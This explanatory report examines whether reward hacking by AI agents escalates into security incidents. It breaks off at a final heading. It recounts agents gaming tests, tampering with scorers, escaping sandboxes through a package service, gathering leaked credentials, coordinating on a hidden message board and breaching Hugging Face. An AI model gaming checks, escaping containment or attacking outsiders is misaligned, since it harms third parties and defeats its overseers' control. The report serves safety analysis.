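# Can Reward Hacking in Long-Running AI Agents Escalate from Test Gaming to Real Security Incidents?

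## What is reward hacking, and when does it become a security incident?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score by a route its designers did not intend, without doing the task that the score should measure. For years the consequences were mostly limited to the test itself, such as a misleading benchmark result or a program that passed its checks but did not work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, still judged the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)". Then, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 software-exploitation tasks, left an environment built to isolate them and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving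 the benchmark. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then disclosed incidents of their own. These events raise the question of whether such a break-in is an extreme form of the behaviour that leads a coding agent to cheat on its tests, or a separate problem that happened to arise during a test.

### The gap between the score and the goal

Developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want. They want working code and count the tests it passes; they want helpful conversation and collect user ratings. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives both as examples of a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real aim. A simple formula expresses how far the two have come apart:

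reward gap = proxy reward − true reward

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this subtraction to single actions. In practice, nobody can observe the true reward directly, which is why the proxy exists. An experimenter therefore needs a second, better measurement that the agent never sees. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built one for coding agents in *SpecBench*. They gave each agent a specification and a set of visible tests, kept another set hidden, and subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one.

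Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers, and supplies ten tests, one of which requires XIV to give 14. The agent writes a program that contains only those ten numerals and their answers. It passes all ten visible tests but none of twenty hidden tests that use other numerals, so the gap between its visible and hidden pass rates is 100 − 0 = 100 percentage points. A program that applies the rules of Roman numerals passes every test and has a gap of zero.

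A program that makes a real attempt but mishandles a few combinations such as CM might pass all ten visible tests and sixteen of the twenty hidden ones. Its gap would be 20 points, though most people would call the failure a bug rather than a cheat. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking because their hidden tests only combine features the specification already requires. Their cases range from features that work separately but fail together to a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Memorising the inputs is clearly gaming, but features that fail together could equally result from limited skill, so the size of a gap does not show what caused it.

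*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is "hackable" if one policy, meaning a rule by which an agent chooses its actions, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would value the work at 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

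Such safe simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent may adopt any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant and scores every policy the same. The theorem shows that hacking is possible, but it doesn't show how likely a particular agent is to find the bad policy or how bad that policy will be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs when the policy an agent learns from the proxy does worse on the true reward than some baseline policy, such as typical human driving. The list of ten numerals meets this definition too, since any ordinary attempt at the program would have done better on the hidden tests.

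OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known early case in which an agent learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around it. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

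The boat agent differed from the agents of 2026 in two ways. METR observed that it had no general knowledge of races or of what people expect from them, so it could not have known that it was cheating, whereas current language models can describe their designers' intentions in some detail. Its actions were also limited to moves in a game, so it had no way to reach another computer.

### Agents, sandboxes, scorers and flags

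A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, running in a loop. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the model reads the task, issues a command, reads the output and issues another, until it finishes or fifteen minutes run out. Long-running agents continue this loop for hours or days with little human input. The seven runs Anthropic examined in its later assessment of its own incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

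Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep their actions from reaching other systems. The sandbox often has deliberate openings because agents need software to work with. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company's agents fetched software packages through an internal service so that they would not have to contact public sites directly. The agents got out of the sandbox mainly through that service.

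The scorer is the program or model that decides whether a result passes. Anthropic calls it a grader in its engineering guidance on evaluations. The scorer's location matters because it affects what the agent can see. Thaman's scorer runs outside the sandbox and recomputes the right answers on data that the agent cannot see, while other tasks leave the scoring code where the agent can read it. METR found that o3, an OpenAI model, reward hacked more than 43 times as often on a group of research tasks where it could see the entire scoring function as on METR's broader set of software tasks. METR did not attribute the whole difference to visibility, because the research tasks may also have been harder and the software around the model differed.

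Many of the 2026 incidents began in capture-the-flag exercises. As Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it to break into another machine and retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag, by any method it can find. Because breaking into a computer is the assignment, the only difference between a good run and a crime may be whose computer the agent enters. If the scorer checks only the flag, the score doesn't show how or where the agent got it.

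### Gaming a metric and affecting outsiders

After the Hugging Face intrusion, commentators argued over whether the agents had "gone rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the word, saying the system had a task and its way of doing it "was to cheat, basically". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and added that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. They were largely answering different questions, as Woodward was describing how the agents pursued a score and Hobbhahn was describing what they did to another company.

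Evaluators' definitions divide along similar lines. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating by its effect on measurement, as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. NIST, which houses CAISI, adds in the centre's background notes that whether a model cheated depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* puts more weight on permission. It counts a shortcut as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules.

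It helps to ask separately whether an action games a metric and whether it has an external effect, meaning that it changes or gains access to systems or data belonging to someone outside the test. All four combinations of answers occur.

| | No external effect | External effect |
|---|---|---|
| Games the metric | A coding agent in the study by Zhao and colleagues submits a "compiler" that has memorised the test inputs. | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in pursuit of passing scores on ExploitGym. |
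| Does not game the metric | An agent given one of Thaman's tasks searches a service log and writes out the matching records, as asked. | A Claude model attacks a real company that shares a name with the fictional target of its exercise. |

The case of the shared name shows why the questions need separate answers. Anthropic had told Claude Opus 4.7 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In four runs the model had trouble reaching its practice target, found the real company online and attacked it, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. It was trying to complete the exercise with the kind of attack the exercise called for, but against the wrong target. Anthropic later faulted the model for recklessness because it had recognised that the company was real and carried on. Recklessness is a serious fault, but it can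 occur even when the scoring is sound.

A boundary crossing is an action outside what the agent had permission to do or reach. It is a wider category than an external effect because it includes failed attempts. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was mistakenly made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage and obtained no information. A security incident involves unauthorised access to real systems or data, or disruption of them, and the victim can be the developer. OpenAI's agents caused an outage in the company's internal package service in early July, days before they reached Hugging Face.

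### Five levels of severity

Cases of reward hacking and its neighbours can be set in order by how far the agent's actions reach beyond the task.

1. Gaming the visible tests. The agent satisfies the check without doing the work, as with the list of ten Roman numerals. Hamin and Edelman found models adding logic to their code that served only the tests. On an internal CAISI benchmark of software flaws, at least 4.8 percent of the logs recorded a success that came from crashing the practice server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

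2. Taking answers from a forbidden source. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, Hamin and Edelman traced at least 0.3 percent of logs to successes that models got by searching the internet for flags and published walkthroughs. In one of Thaman's runs, o3 came across a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the scorer and copied them out. That took two commands, where the honest method takes about eight.

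3. Tampering with the scorer or the environment. On a programming-contest task in METR's 2025 tests, o3 altered the evaluation so that every submission received a perfect score.

4. Leaving the sandbox. By late May 2026, OpenAI reports, agents in its training runs had gained internet access that the company had not allowed.

5. Reaching a third party's systems. The Hugging Face intrusion belongs here, and so does the attack on the company with the unlucky name.

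The ordering is meant for comparing cases in this report and is not an established scale. Adjacent steps can overlap. Hamin and Edelman classify disabling test assertions as gaming, though editing a check could equally count as tampering. Skalse and colleagues call the usual distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering "somewhat imprecise".

An incident also doesn't have to pass through every level. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they reached outsiders without escaping from anything. A single incident can also combine levels. OpenAI first reported that the agents had entered Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR read over a thousand transcripts with the help of AI tools and concluded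 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack grew out of efforts to fool the scorer, and that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked. On that reading, the agents entered a third party's systems primarily to further their tampering, and stealing answers was secondary.

How far an agent strays from its task is also a poor predictor of how much damage it does. AISI's agents targeted strangers, but AISI found no real-world harm from their actions. An agent that never leaves its sandbox could still hurt people if it games a test and faulty software reaches a hospital as a result.

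### Three senses of "escalate"

Within one run, escalation means that an agent starts with permitted methods and turns to worse ones when those fail. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident rarely gave up on a task and often moved to more out-of-bounds methods over time. Escalation in this sense can be identified from the transcript, which records what the agent did and in what order. If the agent's first action was already forbidden, that misconduct doesn't count as escalation.

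Escalation during training is a change in the model itself. If a shortcut earns reward, training makes the model more likely to use it again. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating rose over the runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was copying answers from public websites or from a project's version history. To detect such a trend, researchers have to compare the same model at earlier and later points in its training. The developer holds the records needed for this, and outsiders seldom see them.

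People who say that AI cheating is "getting worse" usually mean that it escalates from one model generation to the next. Rogero describes a progression from straightforward exploits through deliberate cheating to coordinated cyberattacks, but reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes attempted to cheat, with no clear trend by capability. Model generations are also hard to compare because newer models usually get harder tasks, more tools and more time.

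Reward hacking can become more severe across model generations even if propensity, the rate at which a model attempts a forbidden action when it has the chance, stays the same. AISI makes this point about its own flat results. Imagine two models that each try to get around their sandbox in one run out of a hundred. The older one tries a few commands and fails. The newer one finds a previously unknown flaw and escapes, causing a security incident.

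## Why might an agent chasing a score leave its test environment?

On 8 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent in a training run received a spreadsheet to complete, a task unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent reasoned about the problem at length, then tried to break into the internal service that supplied its software packages to reach the internet. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had got onto the internet through the same service.

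### Seven conditions for a break-in

An agent's pursuit of a score can end in a break-in only if seven conditions hold. The spreadsheet case shows how each condition might have failed.

| Condition | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| The honest route fails or costs too much. | OpenAI supplies the missing files with the task. |
| The agent keeps searching. | The agent reports that it cannot open the files, and stops. |
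| It finds another route. | The agent never notices that the package service might offer a way out. |
| That route crosses a boundary. | The agent finds a copy of the files in a folder it may read. |
| Its learned prohibition is too weak to stop it. | The agent sees the opening and declines to use it. |
| The technical barrier fails. | The package service withstands the attack, as it did on 8 May. |
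| Something useful lies outside. | The files are not online, and the agent knows it. |

The probability of a break-in is the probability of the first condition multiplied by the probability of each later condition, given that the earlier ones hold. If each of the seven conditions held half the time when the earlier ones did, one run in 128 would end in a break-in. If any condition never held, no run would end in a break-in.

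The conditions affect one another, though. A more capable model is more likely to notice another route and to get through the barrier, so one change can make several conditions more likely. Some conditions may also hold before the agent does anything. AISI, for example, deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they had no barrier to get through. The agent also only has to expect something useful outside. OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks and acted on that inference.

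### Why access helps with almost any score

The agent with the spreadsheet sought internet access, without being told to, as a step towards finishing the spreadsheet. Researchers call such a step an instrumental subgoal, meaning one an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The idea that very different goals can lead to the same subgoals is older than today's language models.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off, and it would try to break into other machines. An essay on Omohundro's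 website, Self-Aware Systems, explains that programs running on those machines could help the robot play better. The robot would try this even though its designers never gave it a goal of breaking in, because they also gave it no reason not to.

The talk also describes a case of reward hacking. If the robot's goal is to maximize its internal count of wins, it can raise the count without playing chess. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as what they actually want to happen in the world. Developers who have to rely on a proxy reward can't do that.

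In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This claim is usually called instrumental convergence, the name Bostrom gave it. The aims include self-preservation, better technology and more resources, and Bostrom adds that agents will tend to value many kinds of information. For an agent in a sandbox, internet access and login credentials are resources, and knowledge of how the scorer works is useful information. In mid-May, an OpenAI agent that needed a protein database used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it. That task had little in common with a software-exploitation test, but the same kind of access could help with both, though it would not help an agent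 add up a column of numbers it already has.

The main objection in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis, is that a resource may be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Bostrom concedes part of this, noting that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may often find the effort not worthwhile. The objection has less force when the task is impossible by legitimate means, because a detour then doesn't delay success.

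Gallow also asks why an intelligent system must have desires at all. Omohundro's more dramatic predictions, such as a robot that fights its own shutdown, require an agent whose goals extend into the future. A break-in during a test requires only that the agent choose actions that seem likely to produce the required result, and keep doing so until the task ends. The agent doesn't need a wish to survive, a plan for afterwards or malice. Similarly, Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't have a drive to file their tax returns, for example, although filing them helps with most of what they want.

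An agent may not even need to plan deliberately to leave its test environment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* distinguishes between "wanting" to succeed at the present task and "wanting" to repeat the sorts of action that brought success before. An agent with only the second tendency could try to obtain credentials out of something like habit.

### When cheating raises the expected score

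Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0. Let *h* be the chance of passing honestly, *s* the chance that a cheat works, *d* the chance of detection and *c* the penalty for being caught, which comes on top of whatever the cheat earns. Cheating has the higher expected score when

*s* − *d* × *c* > *h*

On an impossible task, *h* is 0. A cheat that works 2 percent of the time and carries no penalty is worth 0.02, so cheating is better than giving up. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a penalty of 1, the cheat's value falls to 0.02 − 0.10 × 1 = −0.08, and giving up is better. At that detection rate, cheating is still the better choice if the penalty is below 0.2.

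On a task with a 60 percent honest chance, the same cheat is worth far less than honest work, 0.02 against 0.60, even with no penalty. But a solvable task offers little protection if the cheat is easy. If the answers are in a readable file and copying them works 95 percent of the time, cheating is worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which again beats honest work. An agent may also try the honest method first and run out of ideas. Its honest chance is then close to 0, and it faces much the same choice as on the impossible task.

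Evaluators commonly penalize a cheating run by giving it a score of 0. An agent that cheats on the solvable task therefore risks losing its 60 percent chance of success, but one that cheats on the impossible task risks nothing, because it would also score 0 if it were honest. To deter cheating on the impossible task, the penalty must leave the agent worse off than an honest failure would.

Real agents follow this arithmetic only loosely. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models twenty small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass every test. Models could cheat by editing the tests or writing code to satisfy the faulty one. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same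 incentive but never cheated. Half the runs included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. Research on human crime suggests that a higher chance of being caught should deter cheating, but the notice had no clear effect.

Adding a sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 further runs, across seven models. The tests had not changed, so some of the earlier cheating may have happened because the models were unsure which instruction to follow.

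### Two papers on the chain

*The Off-Support Barrier* (Watanabe, 2026), a conceptual paper written a month after the intrusion, argues that reward hacking, escape and breach are a single process, "one optimization leaking outward". Training that scores only the result rewards any path to it, so useful subgoals such as gaining network access carry no penalty. The model's reluctance to leave the sandbox is only a trained tendency, and under enough pressure the stronger tendency to solve the task overrides it. On this account, earlier models stayed inside largely because they lacked the skill to carry out a long series of exploits.

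The paper's central proposition is that training data cannot distinguish between models that behave identically in every situation it covers. For example, one model might leave its sandbox when it finds a way out, while another would stay. If training never includes such an opening, both models can fit the data equally well, and the developer cannot tell from the data which one they have. Repeating the existing examples more often does not help, so the developer has to add new kinds of situations.

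This is a limit on what developers can know. It doesn't show that a model will leave, because a prohibition learned from other situations may carry over to the new one. The proposition also doesn't fully fit the July incident, since OpenAI's agents had met openings during training and had sometimes earned reward for using them. Watanabe's second argument fits the incident better. If developers discourage violations by subtracting a finite penalty from the reward, a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty, as in the expected-score example. Watanabe therefore wants the environment to enforce absolute limits and expects training only to make violations rarer.

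Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, turned the chain into a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that draws random inputs many times over and counts the outcomes. Their version has five stages, all of which must occur for an outside organisation to suffer an incident. Capability, reward pressure, task difficulty and the strength of four kinds of security control are random numbers between 0 and 1, and an equation for each stage turns them into a probability. For the first stage, with *C* for capability, *P* for reward pressure and *D* for task difficulty, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the agent games the score are

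1.7 × *C* + 1.3 × *P* + 1.1 × *D* − 3.0

The table shows roughly what the equations give when every input takes its average value.

| Stage | Weak controls | Strong controls of all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent games the score | 36% | 36% |
| It escapes containment | 53% | 35% |
| It obtains usable access | 46% | 25% |
| It keeps that access long enough to act | 32% | 21% |
| It escapes detection | 75% | 33% |
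| All five | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The simulation used randomly drawn inputs and ran each arrangement 100,000 times. The incident rate was 2.498 percent under weak controls and 0.301 percent under strong ones. Starting from weak controls, improving only network isolation lowered the rate to 1.868 percent, and improving only monitoring lowered it to 1.093 percent.

None of these figures estimates how often real agents break out. Ozer and colleagues chose the distributions and coefficients by judgement, did not fit them to incident data, and say the percentages have meaning only inside the model. More runs would make the percentages more precise but would not bring them closer to real-world rates. The team also varied every coefficient by up to 25 percent, 300 times, and found that the strong controls always came out best. That result was close to guaranteed, because a stronger control lowers the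 risk in every version of the equations. The model also treats the stages as largely independent, although one configuration mistake can weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together.

The simulation still shows how small probabilities accumulate. If each run really had a 0.3 percent chance of causing an incident, and runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident in a thousand runs would be about 95 percent.

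### The case that test gaming stays in the test

A sceptic can accept this reasoning about incentives and still doubt that agents which game tests will go on to break into companies. A model that writes code to satisfy a faulty test may have learned a narrow habit limited to tests, just as many people who would glance at a neighbour's exam paper would never burgle the examiner's office.

Research has not ruled out that an agent chasing a score might leave its test environment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control. It rated the evidence on reward hacking, which came from two of the studies, as "weakly plausible", a judgement of the evidence's quality rather than an estimate of probability. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds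 for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory. However, the review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents of 2026. Some evidence suggests that gaming spreads. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game code tests also raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. But sycophancy is another way of gaming a score and does not involve breaching a system's security.

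The sceptic also argues that models may learn not to harm outsiders separately from learning not to game tests, and that the first lesson may hold when the second does not. The expected-score formula treats every prohibition as a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. A firmly learned prohibition might instead remove the option from consideration, however large the reward. The two Claude models that never cheated behaved as if they had learned such a prohibition, at least on small programming tasks. But each made only 120 attempts in the main experiment, and a model that cheated 2 percent of the time would have about a 9 percent chance of showing no cheating in that many attempts.

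Other results suggest that agents do not always obey prohibitions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that telling five models playing text-based games to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not stop it. METR found that the agents in the July attack recognised it as out of scope and joined in anyway. However, OpenAI had reduced those agents' safeguards for the test. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the company found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. A sceptic can reasonably take this as a sign that the July agents were unrepresentative, but it also means that the models' restraint depended heavily on the setting.

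The sceptic's last argument is that a task that tells an agent to hack is a special case. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get round network restrictions and break into servers. On this view, OpenAI directed a hacking tool at a target and failed to contain it, so the incident is a lesson about carelessness.

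The benchmark's instructions are evidence against part of this explanation. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the benchmark creators' prompt required the agent to use the vulnerability it had been given and ruled out unrelated techniques. OpenAI has not published the prompt it used and may have changed the wording, but an instruction to attack one program would not normally permit an attack on another company.

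The spreadsheet case is harder for the sceptic to explain, and so is another from OpenAI's training records. An agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The interface offered no way to set the time, so the agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Neither task involved hacking, but both agents tried it when they couldn't complete the task as intended, which suggests that escalation doesn't require instructions to hack. However, one attempt failed and the other stayed on the practice machine. OpenAI attributes the July intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

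### Evidence that would separate the two views

If small cheats and break-ins come from the same tendency, models that game tests more often should also try to leave their sandboxes more often, and training that removes the small cheats should reduce those attempts. If a separate prohibition keeps models from breaking in, some should game tests freely but stay in the sandbox, even when the task is impossible and they have a way out.

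Researchers could test this directly by giving the same agents ordinary, non-hacking tasks in two versions, one solvable and one not, inside a sandbox with an opening that leads only to decoy systems. They would count attempts as well as successes, so that a weak model's failed attempts are not mistaken for restraint. The experiment by Ozer and Nti could not test this because its agents worked in containers with no network connection to other systems.

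OpenAI holds most of the decisive evidence about the July incident. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren’t just …*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks the company to publish its full prompt and to say which safety training the models had received and which it had weakened or left out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to go further. They would run the models again in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. The most thorough investigations would also retrain models without particular parts of that data. If a model that had never earned reward for small cheats still broke out as often, the explanation that the breakout grew out of test gaming would lose much of its support.

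## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face in July 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, but agents at OpenAI had been using parts of the same approach since May. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and later published a technical timeline. It reconstructed the agents' actions from its own systems and from logs that it recovered elsewhere. OpenAI, which held the full records, published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR published an investigation that it had carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR concentrated on what the agents wrote to one another and in their reasoning. All times below are in UTC.

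### Warning signs from May to early July

The agent that failed to complete its spreadsheet on 8 May accidentally left a file on OpenAI's internal package service. Four days later, an agent in another training run could not get a protein database file it needed for its task. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and the notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. OpenAI explains that the agents didn't have to break into anything, because the shared login it had given them for fetching software also let them write to the service.

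The agents that got onto the internet on 26 May relied partly on information from this board. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had publicly exposed, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack.

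On 26 June, agents attempting ExploitGym obtained administrator access to the package service. One of them created a lasting account there, and the agents kept control for more than a week. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June because agents were scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as an improvised message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

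The agents' traffic eventually overwhelmed the service, which went down late on 4 July. This time the responders found the unauthorised account and other evidence of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. On 6 July they switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

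According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The repairs therefore dealt with the stolen administrator access but not the board. An agent with only enough access to install software could still leave messages on the new copy. The internal research model had also been trained while the earlier board was in use, so some of its agents may have been quicker to try the same thing again.

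### From a message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its new ExploitGym runs, intending each to work alone in its own sandbox. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the package service. By that afternoon, some were exchanging messages again.

Late that evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that others were using the same service and posted a message asking for ideas. METR identifies this message as the start of the main board used in the attack. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

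On 9 July agents took over an application for CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. A user had set up the application on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application gave the agents more flexible internet access than the package service did, and they later used it as a base for the attack. On the morning of 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The credentials belonged to users of the site and allowed the holder to upload files.

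At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's production machines to return confidential settings, including credentials. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it. Until then, only about 20 percent of the agents on the board had been working on Hugging Face, but within hours over 90 percent were. At 16:07, an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face production machine for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrative access across several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system.

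A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but does not know what it was. The remaining agents kept collecting credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and internal messaging system. On 13 July they downloaded private source code and submitted an altered version of one repository for review. The change never reached Hugging Face's products. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day.

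### How the agents worked together

Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and another copied some rows of private data into a public dataset. OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts because the agent had used the board, and 122 of them, about 10 percent, came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model therefore made up a smaller share of the agents in the attack than of these transcripts. This doesn't establish that it was less inclined to attack,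 since the two models' agents may have started at different times and with different reasoning budgets.

The agents developed a rough form of organisation. They gave themselves names, divided up the work and set up personal mailboxes. They posted "HOLD" and "VETO" messages to keep others from disturbing shared resources. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The arrangements did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

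One agent gave much of the early direction. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget, and it took over the first agent's notes. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. It also appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to run experiments for the group, which could ruin those agents' chances of passing their own tasks. Some recruits crashed or ended their own runs, while the others learned from the result.

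METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached. For example, an agent stops when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer handles the submission. On the board, one agent could submit while others waited to learn what happened next. METR could not tell how much of the other coordination helped and how much only kept the agents busy.

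### What the agents reached

The attack affected OpenAI and at least three outside parties. OpenAI withholds the name of one of the companies involved and calls it "Organization 1".

| Whose systems | What the agents did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production workers (machines that process datasets), gained administrative access to clusters and downloaded four private code repositories | Exposure of credentials, source code and some private data |
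| A Modal customer | Took control of the customer's CyberGym application and used it as a base | No compromise of Modal's own platform, according to Modal |
| A user of Organization 1 | Used the person's leaked credentials to store files and stolen data | No evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of the account |
| OpenAI | Took over the package service and, on 19 July, parts of the surrounding research infrastructure | No effect on customer data or products, according to OpenAI |

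Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Modal customer had left an opening in its application that let anyone on the internet run code. This made the agents' task easier but did not give them permission to use the machine.

The most detailed account of the intrusion is Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security expert Schneier (2026) reprinted its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym. They also read operational records about search queries.

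The agents did much less damage than their access allowed. They had shown they could change Hugging Face's computing infrastructure, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

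On 19 July, agents at OpenAI running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left on the package service and used it to regain administrator access. They then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and created connections that may have exposed part of it to the internet. This was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, but it shows how one group of agents can make a later attack easier. Shutting down the July runs alone would not have prevented this, because the material was still on the service.

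### Nine days from break-in to identification

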